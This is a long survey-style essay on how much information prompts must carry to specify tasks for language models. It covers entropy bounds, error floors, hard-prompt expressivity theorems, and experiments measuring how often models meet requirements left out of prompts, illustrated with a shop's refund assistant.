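A formal specification of a set needs only S bits plus redundancy. If the redundancy stays at 10 bits, the task with a specificity of 50 takes 60 bits formally, compared with a minimum of 80 in natural language. The task at 90 takes 100 bits formally, compared with a minimum of 120. Because S cancels out of the comparison, the language with the smaller overhead gives the shorter specification at any specificity.

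The redundancy would probably not stay at 10 bits, because only some sets have short formal descriptions. "At most 60 words" is easy to formalise, but nobody has a short formula for "polite". The choice between a prompt and a formal specification therefore depends more on which properties the writer cares about than on their total number of bits. The theorem is more convincing as a comparison between asking for something and making it oneself.

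The lower bound for natural language also fails at the low end of the range. If any output would do, an empty prompt is enough, yet S + G comes to 30 bits. The gap G measures the extra bits needed to describe an output in full, but the bound adds all of them to every partial description. If the gap instead grew in proportion to the information the prompt conveys, a prompt would need at least 1.3 × S bits, and the threshold would be about 85 instead of 80. Wagner and colleagues give no reason to prefer either version for partial descriptions, so their formula is a poor guide to where the threshold lies. The two versions agree on complete descriptions, which take 130 bits in natural language and 110 formally.

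Their numerical illustration has a different problem. There are 2^1,500,000 possible colour images of 250 × 250 pixels. With an alphabet of 32 characters, each worth 5 bits, a text would need at least 300,000 characters to single one out, about the length of a novel. But an uncompressed file of the pixel values also takes 1.5 million bits, so the calculation shows that an arbitrary image takes many bits to specify in any language. Taking a photograph is easier than writing the novel because the camera supplies the bits, and counting bits doesn't measure that difference in human effort.

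### Shared context

Wagner and colleagues argue that the translation gap will persist however capable models become. But the gap depends on shared context. In the chart example, it arose because natural language also has to cover other subjects. Once the shared context limits the subject to the four kinds of chart, each kind has a probability of 1/4 again and the gap falls to zero.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, provide a way to separate what context can resolve from what it cannot. For a meaning M, an utterance U and a context C,

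H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes. They prove an upper limit on how often any system can recover the meaning from the words alone, and this limit falls as the uncertainty on the left side rises.

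One of Cheng and Cotterell's tests uses about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and about a fifth of these lines omit one. Cheng and Cotterell calculated that a system with only the text could identify the pronoun at most about 93% of the time. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if present and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. Classifiers that used the internal activations of six models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, did little better than this rule.

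In another test, a speaker and a listener looked at the same three colour chips, and the speaker described one for the listener to pick. "Darkish red" is enough if the other two chips are green and blue. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They estimated that someone given only the description could guess the colour to within a set distance at most 70% of the time.

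The experiments do not test how much a model gains from receiving the context, which Cheng and Cotterell leave to later work. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) gives more direct evidence that context reduces the number of bits needed to encode text. The paper uses language models to measure how many bits each further character takes, given what came before. For a large collection of web pages, this number kept falling as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters.

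A model that has the shop's past correspondence could therefore probably work from a shorter prompt than a model that doesn't. The correspondence helps only if it gives the model the same context as the writer. Cheng and Cotterell assume that speaker and listener share the same context, and note that in practice they often don't. If the correspondence predates a policy change, the model will fill the gaps in the prompt with the old policy.

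### An error floor from missing information

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, study how much error missing information must cause. In their model, a user with a task in mind writes a prompt, the system converts it into an internal version, and a solver produces an answer from that version. They treat the conversion and the solving as functions of the system and do not claim that real models have separate parts for them. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal distribution of answers and the one the system gives.

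Their main example is a patient who describes pain to a medical model. The true severity θ is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The right intensity of treatment follows a normal distribution centred on θ, with a variance σ² that represents unavoidable biological variation. The patient reports a whole number from 1 to 10, so every severity within an interval of width 0.1 produces the same report. The model does best if it centres its prediction on the middle of the interval, and its expected loss follows in three steps:

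1. If the prediction is centred on μ, the loss is (θ − μ)² / (2σ²).
2. For severities spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1, the average squared distance from the middle is 0.1² / 12, or 1/1200.
3. The expected loss is therefore (1/1200) / (2σ²) = 1/(2400σ²).

More training data or a better model would not reduce this loss, because patients with different severities have sent the same message. Whether the loss matters depends on σ. The estimate of severity is typically off by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.1, biological variation is much larger than this error, and the loss is about 0.04 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If σ is 0.01, the loss is 100 times as large.

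The floor also comes from the ten-point scale, not from language in general. A patient who used a 100-point scale would reduce the loss by a factor of 100. She could also say that the pain wakes her at night, or answer a follow-up question from the model.

The general theorem concerns K different tasks that are equally likely and together make up a share α of everything users want. Any one internal version of a prompt can serve at most one of the K tasks with a loss below δ. If the information about the task that reaches the solver is at most B bits, the average loss is at least

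α · δ · [1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K]

or zero if the bracket is negative. Suppose there are 1,024 possible refund policies, so that log₂ K is 10, and the prompt conveys 4 bits about which one applies. The bracket is 1 − 5/10, or 0.5. The assistant will therefore follow the wrong policy at least half the time. For comparison, a prompt that revealed the policy completely in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest would also convey 4 bits on average, and the assistant would be wrong almost 60% of the time. Once the prompt conveys 9 bits, the formula no longer guarantees any loss.

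The proof relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links missing information to the chance of a wrong guess, and doesn't depend on any feature of natural language. A formal specification or a conversation with a colleague would have the same floor if it conveyed the same number of bits. The theorem doesn't give the value of B for any real prompt. Mguni and colleagues stress that B is the information about the task that survives all the steps, not the length of the text. A thousand words on the history of the shop may convey nothing about refunds, so a longer prompt does not automatically lower the floor.

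### An error floor from limits on outputs

Their other floor on the loss applies even if the system understands the task perfectly. A developer may restrict what the system can output, for example for safety, and the restriction may exclude the answer the user wants. The loss is then at least the divergence between the ideal answer and the closest permitted one.

Mguni and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care, under a policy that caps the estimate. Suppose the right probability is 0.9 and the cap is 0.6. The best permitted answer is 0.6, and the loss is

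0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits

If a fifth of all cases are like this one, the average loss across all cases is at least 0.065 bits. Only a wider set of permitted outputs would remove this minimum loss. The result looks like non-compliance to the clinician, because the prompt clearly asked for an accurate probability and the answer was too low. Rewording the request helps only if the new wording makes a different cap apply.

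The floor measures loss from the user's point of view, so it doesn't by itself show that the restriction is wrong. A developer could reasonably accept that loss to prevent a worse harm. The floor also differs from limits of the fixed model itself, which would remain without the restriction.

### How much fits into a thousand tokens

A prompt's text can usually carry enough information to specify a complicated wish, although the theorem about missing information might suggest otherwise. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so 1,000 tokens can carry up to about 16,600 bits. That is enough to single out one of 2^16,600 tasks, a number with about 5,000 digits.

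Almost all of those sequences are gibberish, and real prose carries less information. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to measure the entropy of 925 short stories from Reddit and found an average of 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits. At that rate, 1,000 tokens carry about 3,700 bits. This agrees with Shannon's estimate that printed English carries about 1 bit per letter, compared with a maximum of almost 5 for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space.

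Some of the 3,700 bits reflect only the choice of wording, since "at most 60 words" and "no more than sixty words" express the same requirement. But even if only a tenth of the bits stated requirements, they would settle 370 independent yes-or-no questions about how the assistant should behave, while the shop's seven-word prompt settles hardly any.

People can produce this much text fairly quickly. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cites a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimated that people produce about 10 bits per second in a wide range of activities, counting only the choices that affect the result. At that rate, 3,700 bits take about 6 minutes and 16,600 bits take about 28. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, though this matters little for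 a deliberate activity like writing a prompt. The same paper gives a rate of about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) gives a lower rate for conversational English, about 13 bits per second, because it allows for what a listener can predict from context.

Deciding what to say can take much longer. The owner would need about an hour to think for ten seconds about each of 370 questions, and she would first have to think of the questions. The usual limit on a prompt is therefore what its writer knows and bothers to say.

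Some evidence suggests that ordinary users now say less in their prompts. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. The rest left the model to infer the action, for example by pasting in an essay without saying what to do with it. The share also fell from 67.6% to 55.4% among opening messages, which can't rely on earlier messages for context.

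Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer. If so, users may lose little by leaving out the verb, because the context supplies it. The data cannot confirm this explanation, since ChatGPT's users also changed between the two years and people may share unusual conversations. Expert users, by contrast, seem to be moving towards longer and more explicit prompts.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) looks at what people leave out when they do care about the result. Three junior researchers used an AI research agent for two weeks, and the study compared their first queries with the versions they settled on after seeing answers. Across 176 pairs, the first query lacked information about scope in 45% of cases, terminology in 37% and preferences in 33%, with some queries lacking more than one. The sample is small and includes only queries that the researchers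 chose to revise. Still, all of the missing information would have fitted easily into the first query. The researchers may not have known some of it yet, since people new to a subject often lack its vocabulary and may discover a preference only when an answer disappoints them.

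## What no prompt can make a fixed model do

Even if the shop's owner has settled every question about refunds and written the answers down clearly, the assistant may not do what she wants. Its replies also depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which no prompt changes. This limit is separate from the error floors of Mguni and colleagues, most of which come from information that never reaches the model.

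*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what prompts can achieve when the model's weights stay fixed. A hard prompt is a sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary, such as ordinary text. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that a program feeds to the model in place of tokens, so a user can't type one.

In this framework, a task is a finite list of queries, each with one answer, and the same prompt precedes every query. The loss on a query is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives exactly that answer. A loss of ln 2, about 0.69, means p is one half. A prompt solves the task if the average loss is at most a chosen threshold. The prompt may have at most c · Lᵈ tokens, where L is the length of the longest answer and c and d are constants.

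### Finding a prompt that works

Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed prompt quickly, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof by Yu and colleagues starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. For any such list, they construct a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause. A prompt encodes a choice of values by repeating the tokens of the variables that are true. The transformer measures each token's share of the text and makes the next clause's token likely only if the encoded values satisfy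 that clause. A prompt that makes it list all the clauses therefore encodes a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

The construction needs a new transformer for every list of clauses, so the theorem is about methods that must work for every transformer. It doesn't show that good prompts are hard to find for a particular trained model. Yu and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't apply to practical search methods that only look for a prompt better than its close variants.

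A prompt found by search may work only on the examples used to find it. Yu and colleagues bound this risk by counting the possible prompts. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, their formula requires about 100,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the prompt's success rate on those examples is within ten percentage points of its true rate. If the owner wrote her prompt before seeing the examples, a standard statistical bound would require only about 185.

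### Answers that no prompt can reach

When prompts are shorter than answers, there are too few prompts to make every answer likely. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 1,110 prompts of one to three tokens and 100,000 answers of five tokens. For a given query, each prompt can give at most two answers a probability of one half or more. So whatever the model, these prompts can make at most 2,220 of the 100,000 answers that likely.

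The counting argument fails once prompts can be longer than all the answers combined. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, two queries with five-token answers have 10¹⁰ possible pairs of answers, but there are 10¹² prompts of twelve tokens. Yu and colleagues use this surplus to prove that, for a given list of queries and a maximum answer length, some transformer can be prompted to produce every possible set of answers. In the proof, each set of answers gets its own prompt, and the transformer memorises which set goes with which prompt.

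Without a maximum length, they prove that no transformer can do this for certain pairs of queries. The argument combines counting with a property of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer brings together information from different parts of a text:

1. Take two different queries of the same length. Ask for answers that share a long beginning and differ only in the last token, which should be A for one query and B for the other.
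2. There are only finitely many prompts of up to n tokens, and each can make only finitely many pairs of answers likely. Some shared beginning therefore needs a prompt longer than n tokens.
3. The query now sits between a long prompt and a long beginning, and has almost no influence on the last token. The model's probabilities for that token are nearly the same for both queries.
4. The model therefore can't make A very likely after one query and B very likely after the other. If A has a probability of 0.9 in both cases, B has at most 0.1.

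The third step holds because attention gives each token a score s and a weight proportional to eˢ, and takes a weighted average. Suppose one important token scores 1 and the rest score 0. In a text of n tokens, the important token's weight is e / (e + n − 1), which is about 0.27% for 1,000 tokens and 0.00027% for a million. A fixed transformer has some maximum score, so the weight of any fixed number of tokens shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

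The maximum may be large, however. A token with a score of 20 would still have about half the weight in a text of 485 million tokens. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a real model would lose track of a query.

### Very short and very long prompts

Dilution also means that if a prompt grows more slowly than the answer, its effect on the average loss per token eventually becomes negligible. This holds for every transformer of the kind Yu and colleagues define. They conclude that short prompts such as "You are a mathematician" do little for tasks that need long answers.

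That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because a prompt can have a decisive effect on the first token and still barely change the average loss per token. Suppose "Answer in French" raises the probability of a French first word from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1, and the model then continues in French because the reply began that way. The instruction determines the language of the whole reply, but it lowers the total loss by only about 9.2 nats, which is less than 0.01 per token over a reply of 1,000 tokens.

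If the prompt is much longer than the query and the answer, the reply hardly depends on the query, so two queries of the same length with the same last token get nearly the same probabilities for any given answer. For N such queries with different answers, the average loss is at least about ln N, which is no better than guessing at random among the N answers.

Yu and colleagues recommend prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's, and prove that some specially built transformers avoid both problems with such prompts. In a small experiment, they also tested three prompt lengths on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt was an instruction to give a strict proof step by step. The medium one was a hint, which the researchers made by compressing the problem's solution to about a tenth of its length. The long one contained the hints for all 90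 problems. The table gives the number of problems that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short instruction | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

This is weak evidence about length, because the hints also contain far more information about the solution than the short instruction. The long prompt did worse than the single hint, and in one case a model applied a counting method from another problem to a question about logarithms. But the long prompt did much better than no prompt, so the models were not ignoring the queries.

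### Why prompting can still be universal

Other theorems seem to contradict these limits. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. It uses seven kinds of instruction, such as moving along a tape or jumping to another instruction if the current cell is 1. The transformer writes out the execution step by step, and a simple rule extracts the result.

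Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer to run such programs, so the theorem doesn't show what a model trained on ordinary text can do. Yu and colleagues say this is why the two results are compatible. It can't be the whole reason, because their own incompleteness theorem also covers specially built transformers. The two results also rest on different assumptions. Qiu and colleagues allow unlimited intermediate steps and exact arithmetic, and they use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring tokens, so attention isn't diluted as the text gets longer.

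In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about transformers without hard attention, though not about prompts. They multiply every attention score by log n, where n is the number of tokens. If one token has a score of 1 and the others have 0, that token then gets a weight of n / (2n − 1), or about one half at any length.

Soft prompts avoid the limits in another way, since they can contain any real numbers and aren't restricted to a finite vocabulary. According to *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026), even a transformer with random weights can almost surely approximate any function in a certain class of smooth functions, given a suitable soft prompt. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) cautions that an earlier guarantee of this type does not imply practical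 learnability.

One universality result does use an existing model. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) wrote a system prompt with 2,027 rules for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked that the model applied each rule correctly. The rules simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The model receives only two symbols of the computation at a time. A loop adds the model's output to the end of a long string, moves one symbol along and calls the model again.

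In this loop, the model looks up the right rule. Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that the same kind of loop could simulate any Turing machine using a table that predicts each token from the previous three. The universality therefore comes largely from the loop and its unlimited string, and is poor evidence that Gemini could follow any instruction the shop's owner might write.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed size can solve essentially the same problems as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the transformer's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Real models have a limited window, so without outside storage no prompt can make them compute everything a Turing machine can.

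### Which distributions prompts can induce

Prompts may also be limited in which probability distributions they can induce. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, investigated this for a single next token, mainly with four fairly small models: GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, Falcon 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their main experiment had three steps:

1. They gave every token in the vocabulary a random score, then adjusted the scores until the resulting distribution had a chosen entropy.
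2. They started from a random five-token prompt and repeatedly changed it to bring the model's output closer to this target. They did this for soft prompts and, in some tests, for hard ones.
3. They repeated the search from several starting points and recorded the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the output.

Targets with very low entropy, where one token has nearly all the probability, and targets with very high entropy, where all tokens are about equally likely, were easy to approximate. Targets with intermediate entropy were hard, even for soft prompts, which generally did better than hard ones. For these targets, the best prompts tended to produce distributions that were too flat.

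Moderate-entropy targets were easier if a few tokens had much higher probabilities than the rest. Distributions that a language model had produced were also easier than random ones of equal entropy. They were still easier when Wang and colleagues shuffled the probabilities among the tokens or took the distributions from a different model.

Part of the difficulty may come from the last step of the computation. A model typically derives the scores of tens of thousands of tokens or more from one vector of at most a few thousand numbers, so it can't set all the scores independently. Wang and colleagues suspect either this step or the transformer architecture, but they did not establish the cause. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so training on text does not create it. Training can still affect performance, since instruction-tuned versions of three models did worse than the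 originals when the targets were 100 equally likely words of one part of speech.

A failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. Longer prompts left the pattern unchanged, but a better search method might find one that works. The targets are also unusual, since hardly anyone needs a random distribution over a whole vocabulary. An owner who wants refunds in 5% of certain cases, for example, needs to control only a few choices. Other experiments address the separate question of whether a model follows a probability that the prompt states in words.

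### How much the worst cases matter

The unreachable answers in these proofs are unlike most answers people want from a model. The incompleteness proof uses a shared beginning chosen solely because no short prompt produces it. Such a task resembles a list of random labels, which has no pattern to describe, so a prompt has to encode the answers one by one. A refund policy, by contrast, treats similar customers similarly, so a short text can describe it.

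Likewise, the counting argument shows that prompts of 1,000 tokens cannot produce most strings of 2,000 tokens, but most of those strings are gibberish. At the rate that Zhong and colleagues measured, 2,000 tokens of prose carry about 7,400 bits, less than half of what 1,000 arbitrary tokens can carry. There are therefore enough 1,000-token prompts for every typical story of that length to have a different one. In the theorems, only one exact answer to each query is correct, whereas the shop's owner would accept many wordings.

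The positive results have a similar weakness, because a prompt can exist without anyone being able to write or understand it. The prompts in the codebook proof are arbitrary code names, and those of Qiu and colleagues are machine programs. A search might find a string of tokens that made the shop's assistant behave perfectly but did not describe the refund policy. The owner could not check such a string against her wishes or revise it when the policy changed, so it would be of little use as a specification.

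Ordinary tasks can still be too hard for a particular model. Qwen-7B failed 48 of the 90 competition problems on its first attempt, even with a hint taken from the solution. Another prompt might have helped with some of them, but the experiment doesn't show how many. Similarly, when a clear instruction keeps failing, the shop's owner usually can't tell whether any prompt would work.

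## Experiments that leave requirements out of prompts

Leaving a requirement out of a prompt does harm only if the model then fails to meet it. The shop's assistant will probably reply in the customer's language without being told to, but it can't infer that the owner wants a member of staff to approve refunds above £50. To measure how often models meet unstated requirements, researchers list the requirements for a task, leave some out of the prompt, and check the outputs against the whole list.

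### Sixty requirements for three tasks

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They chose three tasks that a company might build into a product: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They collected possible requirements from published prompts, a model's list of likely failures, and a model's analysis of mistakes in real outputs. Three people then kept the requirements they considered important, which left 20 per task. Of these 60 requirements, 40% are conditional: they apply only to some inputs. For example, travel advice should mention visa rules if the destination has any.

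Each prompt in the main experiment included 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers put the requirements in a random order and numbered them. One prompt included numbers 1 to 10, the next included numbers 2 to 11, and so on, returning to number 1 after number 20. Each requirement therefore appeared in ten prompts and was missing from ten others of about the same complexity, so the researchers could compare how often models met it with and without it in the prompt.

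The experiment covered seven models: three versions of GPT-4o, three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and o3-mini, a reasoning model. Each model answered 100 test inputs under each of the 60 prompts. Checking 20 requirements per prompt gave 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 satisfaction rates.

Short programs checked some requirements, and a model judge (GPT-4.1 mini) checked the rest by following a written plan for each one. A person reviewed 1,095 of the verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

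### What the models did without being told

Yang and colleagues used three of the models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini, for the main comparison. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement on at least 98% of the test inputs. This threshold is strict, given that the judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 3% of good outputs, a model that always met a requirement would score only 97%.

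The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones. The second figure is probably too high, because the judge counted a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. If a weather warning is relevant to 20% of inputs and the model never gives one, the requirement still scores 80%.

Models met requirements taken from published prompts 65.2% of the time when the prompt left them out, so developers often write down things that models do by default. Only 14.3% of the requirements from those prompts were conditional, although models miss conditional requirements most often.

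Leaving a requirement out lowered how often models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. It also made behaviour less predictable, as the satisfaction rate for an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Whether a model mentions visa rules can therefore depend on which other instructions the prompt contains. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) similarly traces much of the variation between prompts to missing task instructions or undefined labels.

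Model updates add another source of variation. Yang and colleagues compared versions within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families and counted a regression when satisfaction fell by more than 20%. This happened to 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for example, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. That rate of regression is fairly low, but in a product with 20 unstated requirements, about one would regress at each such update, and the developer couldn't tell from the prompt which one to check.

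### Stating everything

Missing requirements can be added to the prompt, but models met requirements less often when the prompt listed many of them. When a prompt stated only one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. At 85%, an output breaks almost three of the 19 requirements on average.

As the prompts grew, the models followed more than a third of the requirements over 5% less often. Some of these requirements conflict with others. For example, a description is harder to make skimmable without Markdown headings and lists. Yang and colleagues found no obvious conflict in other cases, which they attribute to the models' limited ability to follow long lists of requirements. In one such case, GPT-4o followed the instruction to explain code with analogies and examples 81.3% less often.

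The requirements for explaining code may conflict after all. The list sets a limit of 500 words but also asks for the variables, dependencies, side effects, edge cases, error handling and possible applications. A model that covers all of these may have no room left for an analogy. Some of the decline could therefore come from competing requirements that even a better model could not fully reconcile. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, and found that long lists remain a problem for newer models.

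### Choosing what to state

The 85.0% and 79.7% figures cover only the requirements in the prompt, so they don't show whether a shorter prompt would work better overall. Yang and colleagues tested this with prompt optimisers, programs that search for a better prompt. They started from 60 prompts with 19 requirements each and used Llama 3.3, which handled long lists of requirements worse than GPT-4o did.

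Two of the optimisers already existed. OpenAI's rewrites a prompt without seeing any outputs. COPRO tries out several versions and keeps the best, using a general score from a model judge. The researchers then built two that use the separate checks for each requirement:

- **COPRO-R** works like COPRO, but its score is the average satisfaction rate over all the requirements, including any that the new prompt leaves out.
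- **The Bayesian optimiser** keeps the wording and chooses which requirements to state. It treats each one as a switch, r₁, …, rₙ, with the value 1 for stated and 0 for unstated, and looks for the setting that gives the highest average satisfaction f(r₁, …, rₙ). With 19 switches there are 524,288 settings, so it uses the results of earlier trials to decide which to try next.

The table gives the average percentage of requirements met on the test inputs, and the average length of the prompts.

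| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 80.3 | 83.5 | 315 |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 887 |
| COPRO | 80.4 | 78.5 | 86.8 | 264 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2 | 81.1 | 91.3 | 279 |
| Bayesian optimiser | 77.3 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 168 |

The two new optimisers gained 4.8 percentage points on average, and the Bayesian one also cut the prompts to about half their length. But both gained less than one point on travel advice, and most of the Bayesian optimiser's improvement came from product descriptions. A model that handles long lists better might gain less.

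An average score can hide failures to meet rare but important requirements. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers ask for a refund above £50. If an optimiser dropped the rule that these refunds need approval, and the assistant then never asked for it, the rule would still score 98% because it doesn't apply to the other customers. With 20 requirements, the overall average would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. To keep the rule in the prompt, the owner would have to give it more weight or exclude it from the optimiser's search.

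### How many outputs a developer has to read

All these methods need a list of requirements, and a developer may not know that one is missing. Many developers discover requirements by reading outputs until something looks wrong. Yang and colleagues worked out how many they would need to read, using three probabilities:

- p_relevant, the probability that the requirement applies to a given input
- p_violated, the probability that the output breaks it when it applies
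- p_noticed, the probability that the developer notices the violation

One example reveals the requirement with probability q = p_relevant · p_violated · p_noticed. If the examples are independent, the probability that none of N examples reveals it is (1 − q)ᴺ. To discover the requirement with probability p_s, the developer needs this to be at most 1 − p_s, which gives

N = log(1 − p_s) / log(1 − q)

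Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time, and the developer notices every violation. Then q = 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. For a 95% chance of discovery, N = log 0.05 / log 0.9 ≈ 28.4, so the developer has to read 29 examples.

N is roughly 3/q when q is small, so it rises quickly for rarer problems. If 2% of the shop's conversations involve a refund above £50, the assistant handles half of them wrongly, and the owner notices 80% of the errors, q is 0.008 and she has to read 373 conversations. She may have to start again after a model update.

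The formula comes from basic probability rather than data on real developers, and p_noticed is hard to estimate. For example, an owner who has never thought about approval may see nothing wrong with a friendly message granting a £400 refund. Repeated examples of the same situation also provide less information than independent ones, so a developer who tests with a few favourite questions could read hundreds of outputs and learn little.

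### Evidence from newer models

The conference version of *What Prompts Don't Say* (2026) reports the same main figures, but the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Several newer studies of related questions suggest that stronger models still can't supply everything a prompt leaves out.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 programming tasks built from paid jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each starting from an incomplete request. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test in 6% of the tasks when the model had only the request and the project files, and in 75% when it had the complete requirements. The gap is so large partly because the missing information included details that even an expert could rarely guess, such as how the tests would start the program and what form its output should take.

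*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a requirement that existed only in the checking program. In 720 of its tasks, no solution satisfied all the constraints, and the model had to propose a change to them and an action that would then be possible. GPT-6 Astra recognised every time that the constraints could not all be met, but none of its answers passed the full check because they all lacked an action in the required field. The original prompts had not consistently specified that format.

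Most people would consider it too obvious to state in a prompt that they expect to understand the answer. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied this expectation in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, where eight models carried out research and business projects and reported back to a simulated client. A model judge, which agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 82% of a sample, failed 54% of the 480 replies. The rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the failed replies mentioned files or labels that the client had never seen. Adding explicit requirements for the reply reduced the failure rate only from 52% to 43%, so leaving them out does not by itself explain most of the failures.

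Two studies with models from late 2025 show how much the results depend on which requirements researchers leave out. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 233 incomplete versions of 13 simulated office tasks by removing information, favouring details that a model had rated as important and hard to guess. Agents failed every trial on 146 versions, had mixed results on 54, and reliably succeeded on 15. The other 18 had become different tasks. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 phone-assistant scenarios with unstated requirements that an agent could discover by looking around, such as checking for backups before deleting files. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3%, but the researchers had already discarded every scenario that all their trial models passed.

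None of these figures estimates how often a typical omission matters, and comparing them directly with Yang and colleagues' 41.1% would be misleading. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it, because agents often made a confident wrong assumption when the detail was vague but sometimes asked about it when it was missing.

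### When a less specific prompt gives better code

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, found cases in which leaving things out of a prompt helped, whereas in the experiments described so far it was at best harmless. They used two sets of Python problems. HumanEval has 164 easy problems, each with a short description. The other set was 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, which are harder and come from programming competitions. Each LiveCodeBench problem has a full description, constraints, input and output formats, and worked examples.

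A model rewrote each problem in up to three ways. One version used vaguer words and less informative names, another removed a single constraint, and a third added typing and formatting errors. Ten models, ranging from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, then attempted every original and altered problem once at temperature 0. None was a leading model of 2026.

On HumanEval, removing a constraint lowered the share of problems solved by 11.8 percentage points on average, and vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 points. On LiveCodeBench, the drops were only 0.9 and 0.2 points. These averages are small because many changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out, as the totals for the ten models show.

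| Change to the prompt | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, vaguer wording | 79 | 195 |
| HumanEval, constraint removed | 47 | 240 |
| LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording | 411 | 430 |
| LiveCodeBench, constraint removed | 294 | 387 |

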